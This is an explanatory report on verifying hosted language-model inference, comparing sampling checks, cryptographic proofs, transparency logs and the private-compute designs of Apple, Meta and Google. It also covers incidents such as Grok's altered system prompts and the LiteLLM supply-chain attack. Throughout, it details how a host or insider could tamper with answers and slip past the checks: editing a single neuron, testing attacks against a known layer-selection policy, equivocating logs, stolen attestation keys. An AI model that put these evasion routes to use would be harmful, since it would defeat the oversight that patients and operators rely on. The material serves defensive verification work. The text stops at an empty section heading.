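Unfortunately for the hospital, a small targeted edit is harder to catch than skipped steps. Skipping steps to save money affects many blocks, whereas an attacker who edits a few layers at a single step affects only one, so the hospital has to check half the blocks for an even chance of finding the edit. The good result for poisoned data depends on knowing which blocks to check, since a tenth of all blocks is apparently enough to cover most of those that receive training data.

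These percentages are calculated, not measured in attacks on a running service. They are correct only if checking a tampered block always reveals the tampering. Jin and colleagues tested this assumption with two published methods of planting backdoors by editing weights, and both produced large deviations in the affected blocks.

By the same arithmetic, the hospital could catch altered answers sooner if it checked one block in each of many answers instead of rerunning fewer whole ones. Suppose the triage model has 32 layers, or eight blocks per answer. Checking one random block in each of 8,000 answers a day takes about as much computing as rerunning 1,000 whole answers. If the attacker uses a different model for his 10 altered answers, every block in them is wrong, so each answer has an 8% chance of being caught instead of 1%. On average, the hospital catches him at the 12th or 13th altered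 answer rather than the 100th. If he changes only one block in each answer, the chance falls back to 1%.

Recording made Llama-3.1-8B take 4% to 14% longer to answer and used 0.8 to 3.8 megabytes per request. The hospital's traffic would produce 84 to 375 gigabytes of recordings a day. Checking a four-layer block took 12.5 seconds without a graphics processor, so 8,000 checks would take about 28 hours of machine time. Two machines could complete that many each day.

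### TensorCommitments: checking sampled numbers

Checking individual numbers within a layer is faster than recomputing a block. In *TensorCommitments*, the host commits to the activations with a polynomial, a formula that passes through all of them. It can then prove the value of any one of them with a short message. The verifier asks for the numbers that feed into a chosen number, then recomputes that number from them and the model's weights. For a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, the host spent an extra 0.1 seconds after about 10 seconds of inference. The check took 12 milliseconds and needed no graphics processor.

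At that speed, the hospital could check all 100,000 daily answers in 20 minutes of computing and withhold each one until it passed. It would no longer have to rely on an end-of-day sample that might miss the patient with chest pain. Some uncertainty would remain, because the check covers only some of the numbers within each answer.

In the paper's trials, the method detected 96% of attacks. TOPLOC, an earlier method that fingerprints only the last layer, detected 83%. Several of those attacks were designed to leave the last layer almost unchanged, which puts TOPLOC at a disadvantage. The two methods did about equally well on TOPLOC's own test attacks. The new method also detected 90% of cases in which the host stored weights at 4 bits to save money, while TOPLOC detected 62%.

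These averages say less about an attacker who knows the checks. The paper's limit for that case depends on three numbers: the probability *p* that the verifier selects the altered layer, the fraction ρ of the layer's checkable entries that are wrong by more than the tolerance, and the number *k* of entries sampled there. The detection probability is at least

p × [1 − (1 − ρ)^k]

If the verifier selects the layer half the time and samples 100 entries, it has at least a 32% chance of detecting a change to 1% of the entries. For a change to 1 entry in 10,000, the minimum chance falls to 0.5%. Both figures ignore the negligible chance that someone breaks the cryptography.

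To save effort, a verifier might check only the layers that most influence the answer. The researchers tested this policy against a host that knew it, and every attack escaped detection, though only 4% of attacks both escaped and changed the output. When the verifier chose layers at random, 20% of attacks escaped, and 11% of attacks both escaped and changed the output. The fixed policy misses fewer harmful attacks on average, but an attacker with his own copy of the model can test attacks in advance. He can discard the 96% that don't change the output and use one of the rest, which the fixed policy will never catch. Random choice is therefore safer for the hospital, even though it misses more harmful attacks on average.

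The method also depends on a one-time setup that produces secret numbers. Anyone who keeps them can make false commitments, so the host must not run the setup alone.

### Lightweight proofs and their worst case

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, use plain hashes instead. Each neuron in a network computes its activation from those of the neurons that feed into it:

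a_j = φ(Σ w_ij a_i)

where w_ij is the weight on the connection from neuron *i* to neuron *j*, and φ is a fixed function. The host puts all the activations in a Merkle tree and sends its top value. The verifier then picks a random neuron in the output layer, asks for the numbers in its equation and checks that they agree. It picks one of the neurons that feed into it, checks that one too, and continues back to the input.

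A path always includes the later layers, where two models that process the same input differ most. Checking isolated neurons would be simpler, but a neuron from an early layer often passes even when a different model was run.

Anchuri and colleagues tested whether checking a path can distinguish Llama-2-7B from its chat version, which has very similar weights. The average gap between recorded and recomputed activations grew from about 0.01 in the first of the 32 groups of layers to 0.27 in the last. They also tried to forge records that would pass. In one experiment, the average gap was at least 0.37 in all 3.5 million path checks on forged records. When they swapped the most and least likely words in the correct model's output and adjusted the activations to fit, the smallest gap was 0.03. A verifier would need a tolerance below 0.03 but above the rounding differences between machines.

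These experiments are good evidence that the method can catch a host that runs a different model. A host that runs the right model but alters the computation at one point is much harder to catch, and Anchuri and colleagues leave that case open for language models. If the attacker changes a single neuron in the widest layer, which has *N* neurons, a random path passes through it with probability 1/*N*, so one path cannot guarantee a higher chance of detection. With *N* = 8,192, that chance is about 0.012%. By the same sampling rule as for whole answers, 95% detection takes about 24,500 independent paths for a single answer.

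The proof for one path in Llama-2-7B takes up 3.4 megabytes, including the weights. At that size, 24,500 proofs would take up 83 gigabytes, while all the model's weights take up about 14. Overlapping paths could share data, but to check that many, the hospital would do better to download the model and recompute the whole answer.

Changing one neuron can be enough to change an answer. A language model's output layer has a neuron for every token it can write, so an attacker can raise the score of "not" by changing only that token's neuron. The hospital could stop this attack by always starting from the token that the host printed. The attacker would then have to interfere in an earlier layer, where it is harder to target one token because each neuron affects the scores of many.

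### What full proof costs

A zero-knowledge proof covers every step of the model's computation. It shows the verifier that the committed model produced this output from this input, without revealing the weights, and a false proof has a negligible chance of passing. The drawback is that each elementary calculation becomes part of a large cryptographic one. zkLLM, a system from 2024, is the usual point of comparison.

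| Method | Model | Host's extra time per request | Verifier's time | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, as *TensorCommitments* reports it | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds | 4 seconds | Every step is correct |
| zkLLM, as Anchuri and colleagues measured it | Llama 2, 7 billion | 388 seconds | 2.4 seconds | Every step is correct |
| *TensorCommitments* | Llama 2, 13 billion | 0.1 seconds | 0.012 seconds | The sampled numbers are correct within a tolerance |
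| Anchuri and colleagues' path test | Llama 2, 7 billion | 0.006 seconds | 0.012 seconds | One path is consistent |
| AFTUNE | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.01 to 0.05 seconds | 6 to 13 seconds | The chosen block is correct within a tolerance |

The trials used different hardware, but that hardly matters when the computation required differs by factors of thousands. At 803 seconds each, proofs for all the hospital's requests would keep about 930 graphics processors busy around the clock. Proofs for 1,000 sampled requests would need only nine or ten, but the hospital would then be back to checking a sample. These estimates may be too low, because Jin and colleagues give a similar figure for producing a single token. Newer systems may be faster than zkLLM, but Jin and colleagues still put the overhead of leading ones at thousands of times the computation of an ordinary run.

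A patient with chest pain also can't wait 13 minutes for a proof. For now, full proofs suit occasional disputes better than live triage.

If the hospital uses two hosts and at least one is honest, it can settle disputes with less computation. Anchuri and colleagues describe a protocol in which hosts that disagree compare their records at the halfway point of the computation. If the records match there, the disagreement began later, and if they don't, it began earlier. The hosts keep halving the range until they reach the first step on which they differ, and the hospital recomputes only that step. For a computation of a million steps, this takes about 20 rounds. Unlike sampling, the protocol finds even a single altered number, and it shows both which host cheated and which answer is right. It fails if one attacker controls both hosts.

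### Answers that never enter the record

All these methods sample from what the host recorded, so they cannot check an answer that the host left out. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* places the replay on a separate server with its own hardware and software, so an attacker who breaks into the machines that serve users does not automatically control the check. But that server still depends on complete logs.

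The hospital can close this gap for its own requests. It knows it sent 100,000, so it will notice if the host commits to only 99,990. Better still, it can reject any answer that arrives without a commitment, and check that the committed text matches the text it received.

A verifier who doesn't receive the answers has no such list. A developer checking its own servers is in this position, because the answers go to outside users, and so is a government that wants to know what another country's data centres are running. Such a verifier needs an independent way to know that the log is complete.

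### A design that does without trusted chips

Cankaya tries to supply one in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. The design is for rival states that have agreed to limit AI development. Each side assumes the other could have tampered with any chip it supplies.

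The design puts network taps on the cables that connect the AI servers to the outside. Each tap hashes all the traffic that passes, without interpreting it, and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The host stores the traffic. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the host supplies the matching data to an isolated room on its own premises. Two computers there, one trusted by each side, rerun the work separately and compare results. Nothing leaves the room unless the results match.

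The only computer each side needs to trust is therefore its own. The parts both sides must trust are simple optical ones, such as fused glass fibres that copy a signal and devices that let light through in one direction. Inspectors can examine these far more easily than a processor with billions of transistors. The scheme does not depend on attestation, so a stolen attestation key would not defeat it.

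The design relies on trust in the building instead of trust in the chips. Cankaya assumes that the servers can communicate with the outside only through a tapped cable. A single hidden radio link or unrecorded fibre would make the log incomplete again. The verifier therefore needs continuous monitoring of who enters and what they touch, sensors for radio and sound, and random inspections of the equipment.

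Guards who could ensure all this would also stop someone from fitting an interposer to a server, which removes the main objection to TEEs in the earlier experiments. Much of the protection against a host that attacks its own hardware therefore comes from the guards. The design adds protection against flawed or sabotaged chips, which are a serious concern between rival states but probably a smaller one for a hospital. A hospital also cannot post guards at its host's data centre, though a regulator might be able to.

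Rerunning the work must also produce the same traffic. Cankaya points to Verde, which produces bit-for-bit identical results on several NVIDIA processors by fixing the order of additions and using 32-bit numbers. But a server's cables also carry file transfers, administrators' sessions and other customers' data, and Cankaya asks readers how much of that traffic could realistically be reproduced.

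A mismatch would also be ambiguous, since it could come from cheating, a faulty chip or a bug in the checking software. If the two sides treat every mismatch as cheating, false alarms will wreck the agreement, but if they excuse mismatches too easily, a cheat can blame the equipment. Cankaya does not settle how to investigate mismatches. The paper is a working draft, open to correction, and nobody has yet tested the whole system in a laboratory. The paper is best read as a list of what a verifier would need without trusting the host or the chips.

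### What a perfect proof leaves open

Even if proofs were free and instant and the host attached one to every answer, each proof would show only that y = M(x), where M is the committed model, x is the full input and y is the output. The hospital would still have to make sure that M and x were the right ones.

Anchuri and colleagues assume that the commitment to the model is correct. If a developer planted a backdoor before the hospital approved the weights, the proof will show that the backdoored model ran exactly as built. The host could also commit to last month's version, with its known mistakes about chest pain. Jin and colleagues require the provider to publish the base model's hash before it signs any contract, so that it cannot prepare a bad model for one customer, though it could still prepare one for everybody. With an open-weight model, the hospital can at least compute the commitment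 from its own approved copy.

The input x includes the system prompt and the guidelines as well as the nurse's message. If an insider adds a sentence to the system prompt that plays down a complaint, the model does produce the bad answer from that input, so the proof is valid. The proof is also valid if a router changes the symptoms on the way, because the host runs the model correctly on the altered input. To catch either change, the hospital has to build the full input itself, from its approved prompt, its guidelines and its own record of the symptoms, and compare that with the x in the proof. If the provider keeps part of the prompt secret, the hospital can check only that the hash of that part has stayed the same, not that its contents are harmless.

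A proof also cannot make the host reply. With commit-and-sample methods, the host can refuse a second time when the verifier asks it to open a record, perhaps by saying that a disk failed. The hospital's daily checks reach an altered answer only about once every 10 days, so a host that may lose even one record a day without penalty can claim to have lost the altered one whenever it is checked. Cankaya's design treats a missing record as a failed check. The hospital can do the same, then rerun the request from its own copy to find out what the patient should have been told.

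## Published designs that make tampering visible, and outside reviews of them

Proof that the host ran a particular model does not help the hospital if the model is closed and the host has prepared a bad version just for this customer. Apple, Meta and Google run AI services for phone users that address this problem with a public record of the software that may handle requests. The companies built these services mainly to keep users' data private, but the record also makes it harder to alter the software in secret.

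### How a transparency log works

The keeper of a transparency log is supposed only to add entries, and the structure of the log lets readers notice if it does anything else. Suppose the hospital's host records the hash of every release of its triage service in such a log:

1. The keeper hashes each entry. Four entries give h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄.
2. The keeper hashes these in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single value remains, called the root. If H(a, b) is the hash of *a* and *b* joined together, the root is R₄ = H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄)).
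3. The keeper signs the root together with the number of entries, and publishes both.
4. To prove that the third release is in the log, the keeper sends the hospital h₄ and H(h₁, h₂). The hospital computes h₃ itself, combines it with these two values and checks that the result is R₄. This is a proof of inclusion. In a log with a million entries it takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.
5. When the keeper adds two more entries, the new root is R₆ = H(R₄, H(h₅, h₆)). To prove that the first four entries are unchanged, the keeper sends H(h₅, h₆), and anyone who saved R₄ can check that the two combine to give R₆. This is a proof of consistency.
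6. Outside monitors download every new entry, repeat these checks and compare their roots with one another.

Monitors need to compare roots with each other because a dishonest keeper can equivocate, showing the hospital one log that contains an altered release and everybody else another. Each log would pass the inclusion and consistency checks, much as each user's history looked sound in the earlier example of fork consistency. But if the hospital and a monitor compare roots for the same number of entries, they will find two different values, both signed by the keeper, and can show them to anyone. If the keeper has isolated only the hospital, the hospital can expose it by comparing roots with any other reader. If it has split its readers evenly between two versions, each comparison with a random reader has a 50% chance of exposing it, and five comparisons have a 97% chance.

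If nobody monitors the log, a malicious release can be listed there without anyone noticing, because the nurses' computers check only that a release is listed, not that it is harmless. The hospital would be well placed to monitor entries for its own service, since it knows which releases and prompts it has approved and can treat any others as a sign of possible tampering. If the service loads only logged prompts, an insider who adds a sentence to the system prompt has to record the change where other departments can see it.

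Attestation connects the log to the running machine, so an attacker with a stolen attestation key can claim to run a listed release while running something else. The log will contain no sign of the substitution.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Willison (2024), a software developer, quotes Apple's promise that devices will send data only to servers that can attest to running publicly listed software. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* also requires that the servers give Apple's staff no special access, even during an outage, and have no way to load extra software that would create such access.

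A forum post on ComputerBase quotes a commitment from Apple to publish every production build, including its operating system and applications, so that researchers can compare it with the log. Apple allows itself up to 90 days after the log entry to publish each build, or less if an update comes out sooner. A host with the same deadline could send the hospital's patients 900 altered answers before any outsider had the software to examine.

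Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a kit that lets researchers check the log for consistency, download each release and start it in a virtual machine on a Mac with at least 16 gigabytes of memory. An outside monitor therefore doesn't need access to Apple's data centres to do these things, but running a release locally provides no evidence of what the servers are running.

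Apple also aims for what it calls non-targetability, meaning that nobody can go after a particular user's data without attempting to compromise the whole system. Suppose an attacker controls one of a service's 500 servers. If he can steer a user's requests to that server, he doesn't need to control any others. If the system hides who sent each request and picks servers at random, a request has a 1 in 500 chance of reaching him. He would have to control 250 servers for an even chance, and somebody is far more likely to notice an attack that large.

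Hiding the sender would protect the hospital less than it protects a phone user, because the hospital's system prompt and guidelines would identify it in every request. The software would also still read the symptoms, so an altered release could pick out requests that mention chest pain. But that release would have to be in the log, unless the attacker had also forged the attestation.

In 2026 Apple began running some of this service in Google's data centres, on Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics processors. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two additions that should make stolen keys harder to use. An append-only ledger lists all the Google hardware in the service, and attestation for components that could leak user data depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. A key stolen from a server outside the service should fail the ledger check, and a key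 from one vendor should not be enough for those components. An attacker who could extract every necessary key from a machine on the ledger would still pass.

Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer. It alone controls which software its devices accept, while Google Cloud says the two companies made the host machines' software open source so that outsiders can inspect it.

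Apple (2026) has also published a SOC 3 report on its system for provisioning these servers. A SOC 3 report is a standard public summary of an audit of a company's controls. Such an audit checks whether the company followed its procedures, and it does not replace having experts try to break the design.

### Meta's Private Processing

Private Processing lets WhatsApp users ask an AI model to summarise their messages. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) requires that any attempt to change the system's privacy guarantee make the system fail closed or become publicly discoverable. Meta hired two security firms to look for flaws in the system before launch.

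*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes how WhatsApp checks the protected servers before sending them a user's messages. The phone sends its request through a relay run by another company, Fastly, which removes the user's network address. WhatsApp then checks the attestation of the first protected server and looks for a signed proof from a third company, Cloudflare, that the server's software is in the log. If either check fails, WhatsApp closes the connection without sending the messages. The first server makes the same kind of check on the servers that run the model.

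Meta logs hashes of the weights and prompts as well as the software, which is what the hospital would need. But it shows the weights and prompts themselves only to reviewers who sign a confidentiality agreement. Everyone else can see that a prompt has changed but not whether the new one is harmful.

Hess and colleagues work for the security firm Trail of Bits, which spent 12 engineer-weeks on the review in February 2025 and found 28 issues, eight of them of high severity. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), Meta fixed 16 before launch and partly fixed four. It deliberately left the other eight, all of low or informational severity. The issues most relevant to tampering were these:

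| Flaw | What a malicious insider could have done | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp accepted proofs from any of the logs that Cloudflare kept for Meta | List a bad build in a test log that nobody monitored | Fixed |
| Proofs of inclusion never expired | Replay an old build with a known weakness | Fixed |
| The server loaded some settings after the hardware had measured its software | Make an approved build run extra code | Fixed |
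| The attestation report contained no fresh number from the phone | Reuse the report and keys from one compromised server indefinitely | Fixed |
| WhatsApp believed the firmware's own claim about its version | Run old firmware with known weaknesses | Fixed |
| The hash of a folder of weights or prompts left out the file names | Swap files around without changing the hash | Not fixed |
| Outsiders could not rebuild the software from its source | Hide a small change in a listed build | Partly fixed |

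The test log shows that a log offers little protection when nobody reads it. WhatsApp would have received a valid proof of inclusion, and monitors of the main log would have seen nothing wrong. NCC Group (2024), another security firm, had found a similar weakness in a different WhatsApp system. Extra sections of that system's log, called namespaces, allowed a split-view attack, which is another name for equivocation.

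Leaving file names out of the hash can let an insider swap files undetected. Suppose the hospital's host keeps one file of triage guidelines for adults and one for children, hashes each, then hashes the results together in alphabetical order of file name. An insider could rename the adult file to something the service ignores and give the children's file the adult file's name. If the order stays the same, so does the hash, but adults now get advice meant for children. The summary by Hess and colleagues lists this flaw as resolved, but the detailed entry lists it as unresolved and quotes Meta as still considering longer-term remedies. The detailed entry is probably more reliable.

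The most serious remaining weakness is that outsiders cannot rebuild the software. They can compare a published build with its hash in the log, but must then search a complete operating system for a change that might be one instruction long. Hess and colleagues give the example of a startup program that compares only 4 of the 32 bytes in a hash. It behaves normally in tests, but an attacker's computer could easily make the roughly 4 billion attempts needed to find a malicious file that passes.

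The reviewers' standard was "eventual transparency", which allows malicious code to get in as long as somebody will probably find it later. They thought that in the version they first examined, a single engineer could add code that even Meta's security staff would be very unlikely ever to discover. Meta has since automated its builds and records where each one comes from. This makes it harder for a lone insider to add malicious code, but outsiders still have to trust Meta's build system.

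Trail of Bits also found that WhatsApp accepted attestation from AMD processors that did not belong to Meta, so a key stolen from someone else's server might have worked. Meta now publishes the identities of its authorised machines in outside logs, similar to Apple's hardware ledger. The reviewers also recommended tamper-evident protection for the machines and records of who had handled each processor. They did not attempt physical attacks, and they finished their main work months before the interposer experiments of autumn 2025.

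Cloudflare's role makes secret changes harder because Meta cannot sign its own proofs. But WhatsApp accepts Cloudflare's signature, so the two companies together could deceive a user until someone compared copies of the log. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists this reliance on one honest party as an informational finding.

NCC Group carried out the second review and summarised it in its *Public Report* (2025). CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks* reports that the review took 115 person-days, and heise online's *Writing Help* reports that it produced 21 findings. Reviews on this scale are expensive, so a hospital could hardly commission one for each new release of its triage service.

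### Google's Private AI Compute

Google's design gives the phone less to check. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) explains that Google publishes hashes of the programs that handle requests before it puts them into service. But the phone relies mainly on encrypting the request so that only one private key can open it. Google's internal key store uses that key only for servers that have a pass from Borg Prime, the system that manages all the jobs in Google's network. Borg Prime issues a pass after checking the server's attestation, so Google decides on the user's behalf which software is acceptable.

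*Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes NCC Group's 100-person-day review of Google's system. It lists 11 findings, three of medium risk and none higher. Two of the three could let an attacker overload the service, and the third could help someone work out who had sent a request. The report marks all 11 as reported and none as fixed, although Google says it is working on them.

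The reviewers' side notes are more relevant to tampering than their numbered findings. Google's instructions for auditors did not explain how to confirm that the right key had signed a program, so the check would have passed with an attacker's key. One checking tool could display false input as a valid result, a flaw Google says it has corrected. Some settings that affect security might not be in the log. Only Google, or auditors it gives internal access, could verify whether anyone had compromised the system.

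Anderson and colleagues conclude that the design protects users well against a rogue employee but not against Google as a whole. They consider this unavoidable because Google makes the hardware, which has to read the data to process it. This argument is sound for privacy but weaker for tampering, since a customer can check an answer without hiding the question from the host. Google could also have given its log to an outside company, as Meta did, which would have made it harder for Google as a whole to conceal a change. Google has promised that future releases will let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

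### Signing model files

Someone who downloads an open-weight model needs the simpler assurance that the files are the ones its developer released. In April 2025, Google, NVIDIA and the AI security company HiddenLayer released the first stable version of a tool that signs a model's whole folder of files. Users can verify the signature when they upload the model, choose it for deployment or use it to train another.

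By default, the tool uses Sigstore, a free signing service. Developers prove who they are through an existing online account instead of guarding a private key for years, and Sigstore records each signature in a public log. The log makes split-view attacks detectable only if someone compares copies, so Google's claim that it rules them out goes a little too far. The log is most useful to developers, who can watch it for signatures in their name that they didn't make.

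Google acknowledges that the guarantee assumes sound training infrastructure, since a signature, like a hash, does not reveal a backdoor planted before signing. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) makes the same point and proposes a checkpoint that examines signatures, training records and scan results before letting a model in, and quarantines the model if the evidence is incomplete. The paper does not yet have test results.

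With a signature, the hospital would no longer have to trust its own first download. But a signature, like a hash, doesn't show what the host loads after the check unless it runs inside a TEE.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

The Weight Custody Manifest, a standard from September 2026, puts a model's developer in charge of that check. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, designed it for developers who hand their weights to customers but want to decide where those weights can run. It turns the key-release scheme described earlier into a common format. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, the key broker, which is the service that holds the decryption key, seals the key so that only the attested software can open it.

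Like the earlier scheme, this one doesn't help when the weights are public. It would suit the hospital better if the hospital fine-tuned the triage model on its own patient records. The hospital would then be the developer, and the host would need the hospital's permission to decrypt the weights each time the service started.

All 91 tests that OPAQUE published with the standard pass, but they use made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the graphics processor, so they show only that the example program follows its own rules. The public demonstration runs the broker and the protected software as one ordinary program, with a placeholder key. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential-computing servers at two cloud companies, which is better evidence, though it comes from the vendor. Help Net Security notes that the standard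 does not solve the problem of stolen keys.

### The designs side by side

| Design | What is measured | Who holds the log | What gets refused | Weights and system prompt | Who must still be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Software builds; on Google Cloud, also a ledger of hardware | Apple, with public tools for checking it | The device refuses servers that cannot attest to listed software | The promise to publish builds names the operating system and programs, not weights or prompts | Apple; on Google Cloud, also the chip makers and whoever guards the machines |
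| Meta's Private Processing | Software images, weights and prompts | Cloudflare | WhatsApp refuses servers without valid attestation and a proof from Cloudflare | Hashes logged; contents shown only under a confidentiality agreement | Cloudflare, AMD, NVIDIA, Meta's build system and its physical security |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Programs that handle requests | Google | The phone refuses servers without Google's approval | The published hashes are of programs only | Google as a whole |
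| Model signing | The folder of model files | Sigstore, by default | The user's software can refuse files with a bad signature | Weights covered; a prompt only if it is in the folder | The developer, its training systems and whoever runs the check |
| Weight Custody Manifest | Running software and hardware | None described | The key broker refuses to release the key | Weights covered; a prompt only if the measurement includes it | The key broker, the chip makers and whoever guards the machines |

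Meta's arrangement comes closest to what the hospital needs, because it covers both prompts and weights, and an outside company holds the log. The hospital could improve on it by asking that its own staff be able to read every logged prompt and that the hashes include file names.

### What EU law asks

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks such as poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article does not require logs, attestation or any other specific technique.

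The Act classifies emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for such uses to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. The words "unauthorised third parties" plausibly cover an outside host that alters the triage model without permission, but hardly fit a provider that secretly alters its own model.

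## Known cases of altered live systems and how they came to light

According to Elon Musk's company xAI, somebody twice changed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok without permission in 2025. Grok answers questions on the social network X, and both times users noticed the change before xAI disclosed it.

### The two changes to Grok

In February, Grok's prompt began to include an instruction to ignore sources that called Musk or Donald Trump spreaders of misinformation. A post showing the instruction went viral on X. xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had pushed the change without approval (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). According to eWeek, he added that code reviewers had missed it and that Musk had no part in it. He said xAI reversed the change once users reported it (The Decoder, 2025).

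This change was easy to spot in the prompt but would have been much harder to detect from the answers alone, because an answer that leaves out a source looks much like one from a model that never found it.

The second change came on 14 May, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said the new prompt directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* puts the duration at several hours. Neowin reports that whoever made the change bypassed xAI's review process, and that xAI did not name the person.

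In May, too, users were the first to notice, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*, and xAI did not explain why its own staff had initially missed the change. The change was easy to notice because it affected answers to unrelated questions. If it had affected only answers to questions about South Africa, fewer users would have seen it, and some might have taken the answer for the model's ordinary opinion.

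Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists three safeguards that xAI promised. The company said it would publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks to stop employees from changing prompts without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to watch for bad answers that its automated systems missed. The Decoder confirmed soon afterwards that xAI had published the prompts. The other two safeguards are internal procedures, so outsiders can't tell from the published prompts whether xAI put them in place.

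Publishing prompts lets outsiders look for bad instructions, but a prompt posted on GitHub does not prove that the servers are using it. Someone who can bypass review can probably also skip publication, unless the servers load only prompts from a transparency log.

Outsiders also have only xAI's word that the changes were unauthorised. If a manager had ordered either one, users would have seen the same answers.

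### Three faults without an attacker

A live service can also go wrong without any tampering. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made its Claude models give worse answers in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Began | Fixed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | 4 September, reaching every platform by 18 September | Some short requests went to servers set up for very long ones |
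| Output corruption | 25 August | 2 September | The model occasionally wrote tokens that did not belong, such as Thai characters in an English answer |
| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another | The software that picks each token sometimes dropped the most probable one |

The routing error at first affected about 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

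Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not easily tell their reports from the usual complaints. It opened an investigation in late August as the reports grew more frequent. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Each fault also caused different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

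Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Suppose an evaluation has 1,000 questions and the model normally gets 80% right. Chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 percentage points. A fault that affects 0.8% of answers lowers the score by only about 0.6 points, even if it makes all of those answers wrong.

A larger evaluation would reduce the noise, but it would not find a routing error unless its questions were routed the same way as users' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. Even on a live system, a tester would need many separate conversations, because once a conversation reached the wrong server, its later messages usually did too. Asking 1,000 questions in a single conversation might therefore test only one route.

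Nobody was hiding these faults, and Anthropic controlled the service and wanted to find them. Even so, the first fault lasted 30 days before Anthropic deployed a fix, though it affected 80 times the share of requests that the hospital's attacker alters. Benchmarks and complaints are therefore unlikely to expose the hospital's 10 plausible but wrong triage answers a day.

Some checks could still catch a deliberate change. Anthropic introduced these faults through its own deployments, so a hash comparison with the approved software would have found nothing wrong. The same comparison would show a mismatch if an intruder changed the software without approval. The postmortem is good evidence about the limits of evaluations and complaints, but it does not test hashes or attestation.

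The compiler bug offers some support for recomputing answers on a different kind of chip. The faulty code gave correct results on ordinary processors, so a comparison might have exposed it. But the bug appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (a batch is the group of requests that a server handles together). The same prompt could fail once and work the next time, so a single rerun might have missed the bug.

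### A malicious package that crashed a computer

LiteLLM is a free program that passes requests to models from many providers. In March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of it to PyPI, the public registry for Python software packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the project used to check its software. Attackers had compromised Trivy and apparently used it to steal LiteLLM's publishing credentials.

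The malicious code stole passwords and keys and tried to install a lasting backdoor on the computers it reached. The published accounts do not describe any altered answers. But both versions contained malicious code in the program that runs LiteLLM's gateway, which handles requests and answers, so the attackers could plausibly have changed either.

FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains that the company noticed the attack because a computer crashed. A programming mistake by the attackers made their code start copies of itself until the machine failed. FutureSearch was the first to report the attack to PyPI.

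Only version 1.82.8 contained the file that caused the crash. FutureSearch added the other version, 1.82.7, to its warning at 12:30 UTC, nearly two hours after the attackers' first upload. If the attackers had released only 1.82.7, which didn't contain the mistake, it might have stayed available much longer.

The attackers also seem to have interfered with the warnings. Someone using the project owner's account closed the public discussion of the problem on GitHub, and hundreds of automated accounts filled it with spam. Thirteen users sent reports through PyPI's own reporting system, which the attackers did not control.

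PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the first report arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload and the registry blocked the package after 2 hours and 32 minutes. By the time it was blocked, the package had been downloaded more than 119,000 times, though one computer can account for several downloads. LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI runs the registry, and because LiteLLM's would mean that PyPI blocked the package before anyone had reported it.

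Customers who used LiteLLM's official Docker image, which packages the program with everything it needs to run, were unaffected because the image specified exact versions of its components. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations took whatever version was newest. Checking against a trusted reference would also have exposed the attack, since the malicious version that FutureSearch examined had no matching release in the project's public source code. LiteLLM later compared 20 earlier PyPI releases with that source code and found them clean. It has since rebuilt its release process and now signs its Docker images.

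PyPI suggests that users wait before installing new releases, for example for three days. That would have been long enough here, but only because other people installed the package immediately and one of their computers crashed. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes unless users make an exception for them.

### Routers that rewrote what models returned

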